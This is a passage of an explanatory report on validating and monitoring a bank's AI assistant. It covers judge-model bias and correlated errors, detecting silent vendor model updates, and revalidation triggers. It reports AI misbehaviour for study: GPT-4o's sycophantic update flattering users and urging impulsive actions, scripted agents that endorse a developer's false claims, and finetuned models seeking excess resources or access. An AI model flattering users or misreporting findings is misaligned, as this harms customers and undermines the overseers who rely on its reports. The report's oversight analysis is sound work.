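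The test would have to be fairly large. If 1% of answers from the models trained on human labels were harmful, it would need about 2,300 answers for each set of labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2% with machine-generated labels, and more if results varied greatly between training runs. No test of practical size could rule out very rare faults.

If the normal tests missed no more faults in models trained on machine labels than in those trained on human labels, a bank could stop asking who or what produced the labels and ask only how accurate they were. If the tests missed more faults only in models that had labelled their own data, the bank would need to ask vendors whether the judge and the model were built from the same starting model. If the tests missed many faults whoever did the labelling, better provenance would not be enough, and the bank would have to rely more on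 limiting what its assistant can do.

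## Whether one language model can independently check another

One language model can help a bank check another, but the bank should not assume that the check is independent. Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, and the strongest models seem to share more of them than weaker ones. The bank can measure the effect by having its own specialists mark a sample of the assistant's answers and counting the bad ones that the judge model passed. Until it has that count, a high pass rate from a judge model is weak evidence that the assistant is safe.

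Banks use judge models because testing takes so much reading. Hardship specialists might not get through 12,000 answers before the vendor released a new version, while a judge model could probably score them all overnight. But effective challenge requires independence. A judge model has no bonus or manager to influence it, but it may have learned from the same text or preference labels as the assistant it is checking. Independence for a judge model therefore mostly means that its mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's.

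### Automated testing in banks

*Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking* describes how staff at Virgin Money and the consultancy PwC tested tools that draft text, summarise documents and answer questions about them. They used other language models to write synthetic test data and to score more than a thousand outputs for qualities such as accuracy, coverage, bias, privacy and tone. Subject-matter experts also reviewed the tools' work. The team designed the method to comply with the UK's SS1/23.

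This design uses language models both to write the test cases and to judge the answers, and either step can have a blind spot. If the test cases never include a customer who has already decided to withdraw retirement savings, even a perfect judge cannot score how the tested model responds to one. Experts who review only the scored answers will not notice the omission, so they should also write some of the questions.

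*Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) points out that open text is harder to assess than a number or a label. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* accepts judge models for this reason, but says a bank should treat each one as "a structured evaluator, not a source of truth". For high-risk uses, it recommends calibrating the judge against human-rated answers, with periodic expert checks.

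Judge models agree fairly well with experts on financial work. In *ICBCBench* (2026), a test of financial research reports, judge models agreed with experts about which of two reports was better in 72.9% of comparisons, while experts agreed with one another in 71.1%. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) reported similar agreement for financial agents, 73.3% between its automated evaluator and experts and 71% between experts. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), 26 payments professionals rated language models' explanations of merchant risk, and their ranking largely matched that of the judges. They rated only five explanations, so this is thin evidence.

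As with preference labels, though, a good overall agreement rate can hide a consistent mistake about customers in arrears.

### Judges that favour familiar text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), an early study of judge bias, tested whether models prefer their own writing. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now long out of date, summarise news articles and then compare the summaries. If two models judged the same pair without favouritism, their confidence in their own summaries would add up to 1, but the totals were higher. When the researchers finetuned models to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for it also grew.

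A strong model may favour its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate justified self-preference from bias, and found that much of the self-preference of capable models was justified. But when a strong model had answered wrongly, it favoured its own answer more than a weaker model did when it was wrong. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this bias.

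A bank can easily avoid using a model to judge itself, but a connection through training data is harder to avoid because the vendor may not disclose it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of connection. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then finetuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these copies, their "students", against one another. For each pair of judges, the researchers calculated how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average win rate that the student received from both. A score of 20% means that the judge gave its own student a win rate one fifth above that average.

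The table gives the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the student.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures come from a pair of judges with strong leakage. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero. Leakage was also smaller on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, than on subjective ones, which include most questions about how to treat a customer in debt.

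In one experiment, each large model only chose between two answers instead of writing answers for the student to imitate, and the student learned from these preferences by DPO. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. Labels therefore seem to pass on much less of a judge's preferences than full answers do. If a bank built its assistant on Olmo 3 Instruct and tested it with GPT-4.1, which labelled about half of that model's preference pairs, its scores might be slightly too high. Li and colleagues did not test that combination, and current judges may behave differently.

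Later work has found favouritism within model families too. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers 9,312 times, and no model judged its own answers. They measured bias by comparing how different judges treated the same family, because comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mostly measures which family writes better answers. Every family got more support from its own judge than from other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and the effect remained after they controlled for human ratings.

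Much of this effect seems to arise because a judge can predict text from its own model family more easily. Controlling for that shrank the effect by 61%. The same judges had a strong position bias. They changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, so a bank should run each comparison in both orders.

The bias may be weaker in stronger judges. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that used recent frontier models as judges, found no strong tendency for them to grade models from their own families more leniently. Its judges graded answers as acceptable or not, which is closer to a bank's pass-or-fail test than choosing the better of two answers.

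### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge model that does not favour any developer's models can still miss an error that it would also make. For example, if the assistant tells a customer that an early withdrawal from a retirement account is free of tax, a judge that gets the same tax rule wrong will mark the answer as correct.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share wrong answers. In a comparison of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade others, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader.

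*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with nine judges and 39 models. The judges marked free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the solutions, and gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This held after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one example, a Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model scored ten percentage points higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions. In a separate analysis of 130 models, mistakes were more alike among the more capable models.

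A natural response is to use several judges and take a vote, but the votes add less than their number suggests. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they contain about as much information as this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With no correlation, nine judges count as nine. With a correlation of 1, they count as one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to labels on shopping products, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied it to preference pairs.

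| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: combinations of models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

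The three frontier judges in the fourth row came from three companies and were right 91–93% of the time. A careful bank might choose such a panel, yet these judges made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mislabeled test pairs may explain some of this excess. If the recorded "correct" choice is wrong, every good judge will appear to err on that pair, and this matters most when judges make few real errors.

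It is also unclear whether preference training causes the overlap in errors. Hossain and colleagues tested this by training small judges with reinforcement learning on preferences, and the correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Machine-generated preference data remains a plausible cause of shared mistakes among frontier models, but these results do not support that explanation.

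### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose the assistant answers badly in 10% of cases and a reviewer misses 20% of the bad answers. Then 2% of all cases are undetected bad answers. If shared training raises the reviewer's miss rate to 60%, that share rises to 6%. At 10,000 conversations a month, that is 600 undetected bad answers instead of 200.

The worse reviewer also makes the assistant look better. If 10% of the assistant's answers are bad and neither reviewer raises false alarms, the reviewer that misses 20% of errors reports that 8% of answers are bad, and the one that misses 60% reports 4%. A bank that compared the two reports without checking either reviewer might well prefer the reviewer that shares the assistant's faults.

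Adding a second judge helps less when both judges tend to miss the same bad answers. If 10% of answers were bad and one judge missed 20% of those, 2% of all answers would be bad and undetected. Adding a second judge with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.4% if the two judges' misses were unrelated, but only to about 1.3% if their misses had a correlation of 0.56, like the frontier judges' errors.

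The 60% miss rate is only an illustration. The actual rate could vary by judge, assistant and topic, so a bank has to measure it.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Once a bank knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the judge's overall result. Let θ be the true share of good answers, q₁ the share of good answers that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge passes some good answers and some bad ones, so the pass rate it reports is

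$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives the correction, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the judge passes 92% of the assistant's answers, and that it passes 98% of good answers (q₁ = 0.98) and fails 60% of bad ones (q₀ = 0.60). The true share of good answers is 0.52/0.58, or about 89.7%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 897 are good, and the judge passes 879 of them. It also passes 41 of the 103 bad ones, for a total of 920. A bank that relied on the judge's pass rate would report 80 bad answers instead of 103.

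The correction adds uncertainty because the bank must estimate q₀ and q₁ from a limited number of answers that people have marked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting margin of error. If specialists had marked 100 good and 100 bad answers to measure the judge, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate would be roughly 85% to 97%. Ignoring the judge's errors would give a misleadingly narrow range of about 90% to 94%.

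In this example, the bank would do better without the judge. If its specialists marked 200 randomly chosen answers, they would know the pass rate to within about four percentage points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human votes between chatbots. For each of the seven judges they tested, the human labels gave a more precise result on their own than when used to correct the judge. The stronger judges came close, though, and on an easier benchmark a small judge was good enough.

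A judge is much more useful for finding bad answers than for counting them. In the example, it fails 80 of the 1,000 answers, and about 62 of those are bad. A specialist who read 80 answers at random would find only about eight bad ones. The judge passed the remaining 41 bad answers, so the specialists should also read a random sample of the answers it passed.

### Why the labels must come from people and match the use

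The correction works only if the judge errs at the same rate on the assistant's answers as on the answers used to measure q₀ and q₁, so the bank cannot take these values from the judge's developer or a public benchmark. If q₀ were 0.40 for the assistant's answers instead of 0.60, the same reported pass rate of 92% would mean a true pass rate of 84.2%. The share of bad answers would then be 15.8%, almost double the 8% the judge reported.

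*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's quality can depend heavily on which model it is judging. Fiedler measured quality as q₀ + q₁ − 1, so that a perfect judge scores 1 and one that does no better than chance scores 0. On biology questions, a Mistral judge scored 0.38 on answers from a Qwen model but only 0.09 on answers from a Gemma model. A Gemma judge had the same difficulty with the Gemma model's answers, so a shared family is probably not the whole explanation. When Fiedler applied the same error rates to both models, a comparison favoured the wrong one with high confidence.

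A bank that switches to a new base model should therefore measure its judge's error rates again, even if the judge has not changed. It should also measure them separately on important topics. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, used 164 hand-labelled pairs of comments to correct a judge's decisions on 65,704 pairs. The paper notes that this correction assumes constant error rates across the pairs. That assumption is doubtful for the assistant, because a judge may easily spot a wrong late fee but miss a warm, well-written answer that encourages a customer to withdraw retirement savings.

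People have to supply the labels because another model may share the judge's mistakes. If both pass the same harmful answers, q₀ will look close to 1 and the correction will change almost nothing. The bank also needs enough real bad answers. If 1% of answers are bad, specialists would have to read about 10,000 at random to find 100. They could save time by writing bad answers themselves, but the judge may catch obvious planted errors more easily than the assistant's natural ones.

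No correction can help if the judge gives every answer the same result. With the error rates in the example above, correcting the result of a judge that passed every answer would give an estimate of 103% good answers. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's ordering assistant for food and drink brands. In 100 test conversations, the automated quality gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

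The judge had described many of the problems, writing 114 notes across 220 conversations about faults in the shopping cart or in how the assistant handled order confirmations. But its criteria covered only the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of those notes under brand voice. The gate did not use the judge's scores anyway, and failed a conversation only when the system crashed or broke a fixed rule.

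A bank could easily repeat this design mistake. If its criteria are accuracy, tone and helpfulness, the judge model has nowhere to record that the assistant should have transferred a customer in arrears to a person. A serious failure should also stop the launch until someone independent of the developers has reviewed the failure.

### How to make the check more independent

Choosing a judge from another developer is a sensible start because it reduces favouritism towards familiar text. *CoEval* (2026) drops any judge from the same vendor as the model it is testing. But a judge's developer is a poor guide to which mistakes it shares with other models. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, switching model families lowered the correlation from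 0.53 to 0.34.

Mixing strong and weak judges may make their errors more independent. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. However, a majority vote of the three best frontier judges was right on 93.3% of general preference pairs, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. On safety pairs, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. A bank might use a weaker judge to flag extra answers for people to read, without letting it outvote a stronger one.

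A simple program can do some of the checking without a judge model. It can compare a quoted late fee with the bank's price list, or check whether the assistant offered a transfer when the customer's account was in arrears. These checks cannot share a language model's misconceptions, although the people who write them can make mistakes. Breaking an answer into parts that a program can check leaves less for the judge model to assess, mostly matters such as tone and whether the advice suits the customer.

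Knowing who labelled the assistant's preference data would help a bank choose a judge, but it is not essential for every topic. If specialists have measured q₀ on the assistant's own bad answers about a topic, any blind spot the assistant and judge share on that topic will already have lowered q₀. This is a good argument for validating only the use, but it does not apply to topics that nobody sampled, where the bank has little evidence except the two models' histories.

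### The limits of human reviewers

Specialists disagree with one another too. Experts in *ICBCBench* and *AgenticFinBench* agreed on about 71% of comparisons, and different experts' scores in *ICBCBench* differed by about 15 points on average. Awuni and colleagues recruited three graduate-level researchers to check their results, excluded one for failing quality criteria, and found that the other two agreed on 66.5% of items. If a bank treats one specialist's opinion as the truth, it will mistake some of the specialist's errors for the judge's.

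*AgenticFinBench* dealt with this by having two experts mark each answer independently and a third settle disagreements. A bank could do the same and keep a record of the disagreements as a sign that its criteria are unclear. Two specialists may reasonably differ over how much sympathy a customer needs, but if they differ over whether the assistant may discuss a retirement withdrawal, the bank needs to settle its policy before concluding that the judge is wrong.

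Groups of people still have an advantage over groups of models because people's errors overlap less. On the dataset where Kohli found nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, human annotators were equivalent to 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. A bank should therefore have people review some unanimous verdicts, as well as the cases where its model judges disagree.

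### Agents that do the validator's work

Some developers want language models not only to score answers but also to act as agents that read a model's documentation, run tests and draft findings for a bank's validators. Ahmadi Achachlouei argues in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (November 2026) that the usual comparison with manual work overstates what such agents contribute, because part of the improvement would come from tidier records and automatic tests, which a bank could have without a language model.

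He therefore proposes a baseline that runs those tests alone, and credits an agent only with faults that the baseline does not report. To test the scoring, he built six versions of an invented credit scorecard containing five faults and wrote scripts that imitate good and bad agents. One script repeated what the baseline had reported. An ordinary count would credit it with three of the five faults, but his rules gave it no credit because it found neither of the two faults that the baseline had missed.

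Another script accepted whatever the developer said. It also found three faults on the ordinary count, but it endorsed all three of the developer's false statements. In one of the test's notes, a developer claims that a model's calibration is acceptable, although the model predicted 20 defaults in a group of borrowers that had 45. A real agent could make the same mistake by reading a vendor's account of its preference data and reporting the vendor's assurances as findings.

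Ahmadi Achachlouei has not yet tested a real agent, so the study is evidence about how to score agents, not about whether they help. It also shows that a short trial would tell a bank little, because an agent that made no serious mistake in 12 independent cases could still have a true failure rate of 22%. His planned pilot would produce 24 outputs for two human validators to score without knowing which came from the agent. Those should be enough to check whether the validators can score such work consistently, but they are far too few to show that an agent is reliable.

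## Whether monitoring catches changes after deployment

A validation report describes the assistant as it was when the bank tested it, but the vendor may change the underlying model a month later. Monitoring can now detect such a change within about a day, for a few dollars a year. Showing whether the change harmed anyone takes much longer, because a serious fault may appear in only one answer in a hundred. A bank has to test directly for such a fault to catch it, using questions it chose before the change.

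### What can change while the bank's code stays the same

The most obvious change is a new version of the base model. Vendors often let customers request a model by a general name, or alias, and the vendor chooses which version they get. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

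The vendor may also have trained the new version differently. It might have added preference data, switched to another judge model or rewritten the judge's criteria, as Nvidia can do between training rounds. The bank would see only a new version number, or no change if it used an alias.

The vendor can change a model's answers without retraining it, by editing the hidden instructions it gives the model, adjusting a safety filter or running the model at lower numerical precision to save money. Mistakes by the vendor can also change the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

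The rate of bad answers can also rise because customers change. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) distinguishes three causes of change: silent updates by a vendor, shifts in what users ask, and prompts that grow longer and gradually lower the quality of the answers. Suppose the assistant gives bad answers to 4% of customers in arrears and 0.5% of everyone else. If customers in arrears account for 5% of conversations, about 0.7% of all answers are bad. In a recession their share might rise to 15%, which would push the overall rate to about 1% with no change in the model.

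A bank can separate these causes by asking the assistant the same set of questions every week. If its answers get worse, something in the system has changed. If they stay the same while live conversations get worse, the customers or their questions have probably changed, and the bank should compare results topic by topic. The bank also has to keep its judge model fixed, because a stricter judge would make an unchanged assistant look worse.

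### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the preference signals for GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. It released the update over two days, April 24 and 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

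The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, explained more briefly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

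Those ratings came from human users, so the episode is weak evidence against machine labels in particular. It shows the danger of changing a preference signal, whether people or machines supply it. Machine labels may still have played some part, since OpenAI says its reward signals come from a variety of sources.

Before the release, OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI's pre-launch tests didn't include one for sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the users' reaction.

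A bank could easily make the same mistake. If it chose between two versions of its assistant by customer satisfaction, it might well pick the one that encouraged a determined customer to withdraw retirement savings, since that customer would leave the conversation pleased. The bank's hardship specialists are more likely to object, and their objections should be able to stop a launch even when satisfaction scores are good. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on similar grounds.

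OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it could see a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for about five days.

Few banks would notice flattery in their models as quickly as it was noticed in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users and flattered them conspicuously. Customers rarely complain about advice they wanted to hear, and a bank with 10,000 conversations a month about missed payments would have only about 1,700 of them in five days.

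### Detecting a changed model through its interface

Researchers have developed tests that detect a changed model from its answers alone. In an early version by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, the tester puts about 25 prompts to a model, collects around ten answers to each, and does the same again later. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test compares similarity within each batch to similarity between the batches:

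$$M = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

Here k̄_PP is the average similarity between two answers from the first batch, k̄_QQ is the same for the second batch, and k̄_PQ is the average similarity between an answer from the first batch and one from the second. If the model has not changed, M should be close to 0. The tester can judge whether M is suspiciously large by shuffling the answers between the batches many times and counting how often the shuffled batches give a value at least as high.

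In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the originals, and 11 gave detectably different answers. Their test detected a typical alteration, such as lower numerical precision, about 77% of the time. They could also tell that a model had been trained on computer code from its continuations of Wikipedia articles. This is encouraging for a bank, because training on new preference data would probably also leave traces in answers on unrelated subjects.

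Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 commercial services and recorded the probabilities of the first token in each reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services, but none at the 19 run by OpenAI. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply, so nobody has confirmed what changed. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the services they could reach on a large marketplace returned the probabilities the method needs.

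Chauvin and colleagues (2026) detected model changes using only the text of the answers. They looked for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words, because even a tiny change to the model can shift how often it chooses each one. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. For one of the eight, a public changelog confirmed that the hosting company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

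None of these tests can show whether a change matters to customers. Harmless maintenance could trigger an alert, and a pass covers only the prompts tested. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing to check unofficial resellers of well-known models, cautions that a pass does not certify that a service supplies the right model.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino's method gives a bank more information about what changed, because it sorts answers by meaning. They propose recording the share of each kind of answer and measuring how far the shares have moved, either since the last period or since the start. A bank should make both comparisons. If the share of answers encouraging a withdrawal rose by one percentage point a month, no monthly comparison would look alarming, but the share would be 12 points higher after a year. Garcia-Lorite and Merino have not yet tried this on a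 model over time.

The measured distance is almost never zero, even for an unchanged model. If a model suggests a payment plan in 80% of answers, refers the customer to a person in 18% and encourages the withdrawal in 2%, two batches of 200 answers would differ by about 0.04 on average by chance. Small batches can also miss rare answers. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a model for the best music album, adding that the user disliked its usual choice, they saw seven different albums in 50 answers and 11 in 300.

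In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured this noise by comparing two batches of answers from the same model. Kaplan then finetuned small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested them on other subjects, such as whether they would seek more resources or access than a task needed. In a preliminary run, the overall score for seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of the seven had shifted. A bank that tracked a single average score for its assistant could miss a change in the same way.

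Kaplan's most useful result for a bank concerns models that reason before answering. A Qwen model trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful behaved about as well, with its reasoning switched on, as one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its share of acceptable answers on resources and access was 30 percentage points lower than the other model's. Reasoning costs money, so a bank or its vendor may well shorten it after deployment, and doing so could expose a fault that earlier tests missed.

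### How many answers a bank has to check

Suppose that 1% of the assistant's answers breach the bank's policy and an update raises this to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in a test at the 5% level, the bank needs n answers from each period:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The breach rates before and after the update are p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. They add up to 2.8, the number of standard errors Kaplan uses for the smallest change a test can reliably detect. For a rise in the breach rate from 1% to 2%, n is about 2,300.

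At three minutes an answer, specialists would need about 115 hours per period to grade the answers. A judge model could grade them instead, but if it passed 98% of good answers and failed only 60% of bad ones, its mistakes would make the difference harder to detect, and it would have to grade about 13,000 answers per period.

The number depends heavily on how common breaches are:

| Rise in breach rate | Answers needed in each period |
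|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 |

A bank can therefore read far fewer conversations if it tests where breaches are most likely. Suppose the assistant encourages the withdrawal in 10% of answers to customers who have already decided, and an update doubles this rate. The bank could detect the rise with about 200 such test conversations before the update and 200 after it. If only one real customer in 1,000 has already decided, a random sample of 2,300 live conversations would include about two of them, so the bank would almost certainly miss the change.

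The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Kaplan tested most questions in six wordings but counted the six as one in the statistics, because a model tends to answer them alike. A bank that asked 23 questions 100 times each would have good evidence about those questions but much weaker evidence about the rest of its customers' questions.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a bank ran one independent test a month at the 5% level, it would have about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It would probably test several topics, which would raise that chance. The bank could require a second test, with fresh answers, to confirm the first. That would cut the monthly risk of a false alarm from 5% to 0.25%, but also cut the chance of catching a real rise from 80% to 64%.

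### When the assistant's answers become training data

A bank that scores its assistant's conversations every month may be tempted to use the scores for training, for example by pairing high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and finetuning the assistant on the pairs. The bank would then no longer be keeping its monitoring data separate from its training data. If the judge model gives longer answers higher scores, the assistant will learn to write longer answers and its scores will rise, so the bank's reports would show an improvement whether or not customers got better service. A Canadian bank would have to manage this feedback loop under OSFI's Guideline E-23.

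Most experiments on such loops involve models trained on generated text, without preference labels. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, found that a model's answers stayed correct but became less varied, and that fresh data slowed this decline without stopping it. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that models stayed within 3% of their normal performance when up to 20% of their training data was synthetic, but did 8–15% worse when the share exceeded 30%. Those experiments ran for at most three rounds. Much preference data is machine-generated from the start, so a bank should not treat 20% as a safe limit for its own pairs.

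Recent theory suggests that mixing in human data could help. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining converges towards whatever part of the data does not depend on the model being retrained, even if that part is small. For a bank, that part could be its specialists' labels. But a judge's fixed bias does not depend on the model either, so retraining might converge towards that bias too.

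A simple calculation shows how much the share of human labels could matter. Suppose that training on specialists' labels alone would produce an assistant that encourages a withdrawal in 1% of hardship answers, while each round of training on the judge's labels adds one percentage point to the current rate. If a is the share of labels from specialists and x_t is the rate in per cent after round t, then

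$$x_{t+1} = a \cdot 1 + (1-a)(x_t + 1)$$

Without specialists' labels, the rate rises by one percentage point every round. It levels off at 10% if specialists supply 10% of the labels, and at 2% if they supply half. Real training would not follow such a simple rule, but as long as the judge keeps its bias, human labels can limit the damage but not remove it.

*SynthSentry* (2026) cites a proof that retraining on selected answers moves a model towards human preferences when the selection is reliable. A bank cannot assume that a judge is reliable if nobody has checked it on hardship cases. Human feedback can also be unreliable, as the ratings in the GPT-4o update were. A bank that trains on its own conversations should permanently keep some of them out of training and have its specialists grade them, so that it has one measure of quality that training cannot directly improve.

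### What version pinning and vendor notice can secure

Pinning means requesting one fixed version of a model instead of an alias. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to pin. The study used 14 long conversations in which a simulated user raised conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. In August 2025, the model behind the alias "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, as helpful behaviour. By October, the ratio had reversed. The sample was small and another model did the grading, but the difference was very large. Although the behaviour improved, a bank that had validated the alias in August would have had no valid test results for the model it was using in October.

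A pinned version protects a bank from changes to the preference data, judge or criteria if the vendor honours it, because these changes normally reach customers through a newly trained model. It does not protect the bank from changes to the filters, hidden instructions or routing around the model. For example, Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own service does not have.

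The bank also has to trust that the vendor is running the version it names. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers' services in 2026. All nine gave their models version identifiers, but only five documented a version that customers could pin, and none let an outsider verify which model was running. Verification is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each model by a code computed from its contents, which lets customers check that the model is still the one they tested.

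Vendors also retire pinned versions. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, although Amazon listed it until September. Pinning gives the bank time to test a replacement, and the contract should make that period longer than a validation takes.

Vendor notice helps if the contract specifies what the vendor must report. A clause about "material" changes lets the vendor decide which changes are material, and OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A bank would do better to require notice of any new preference data, judges, criteria, filters or precision settings. Even a conscientious vendor cannot give notice of side effects that its own tests missed.

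The contract should also allow the bank to run its tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms, either explicitly or through broad clauses about competing products. A vendor is unlikely to object to a bank testing its own assistant, but written permission would remove any doubt.

### What should trigger revalidation

Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers for vendors. A large change in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, drift in the answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter would require disclosure. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations. A bank could adapt the idea to its own assistant:

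| What the bank learns | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The vendor is replacing or retiring the model version | Validate the new version before switching |
| The vendor has changed a filter, hidden instruction or precision setting | Repeat the targeted tests, starting with hardship |
| The bank wants to shorten or switch off the model's reasoning | Validate the assistant again with the new setting |
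| A change detector raises an alarm without any notice from the vendor | Repeat the check, run the targeted tests and ask the vendor for an explanation |
| Harmful answers exceed the limit the bank set beforehand | Restrict the topic immediately, then revalidate |
| Customers ask about something the tests barely covered | Write and run tests for that topic |
| The bank's judge model changes | Have the old and new judges mark the same stored answers |

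The bank should also decide in advance who can restrict the assistant without waiting for a committee. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o in about a day because it still had that version. A bank that uses an alias may have no earlier version to return to. If so, its quickest remedy would be to transfer customers in arrears to a person until its specialists had checked the new version.

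## One bank assistant validated under each view

Suppose a bank wants a language model to draft its replies to customer complaints. Its developers download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and retrain even if its original training data is secret. They take past complaints, remove the personal details and have the model write two replies to each. A vendor's judge model picks the better reply in each of the 20,000 pairs, and the developers finetune the open-weight model on those choices with DPO. Once the model is in use, an employee approves, edits or rejects every draft before anything is sent to the customer.

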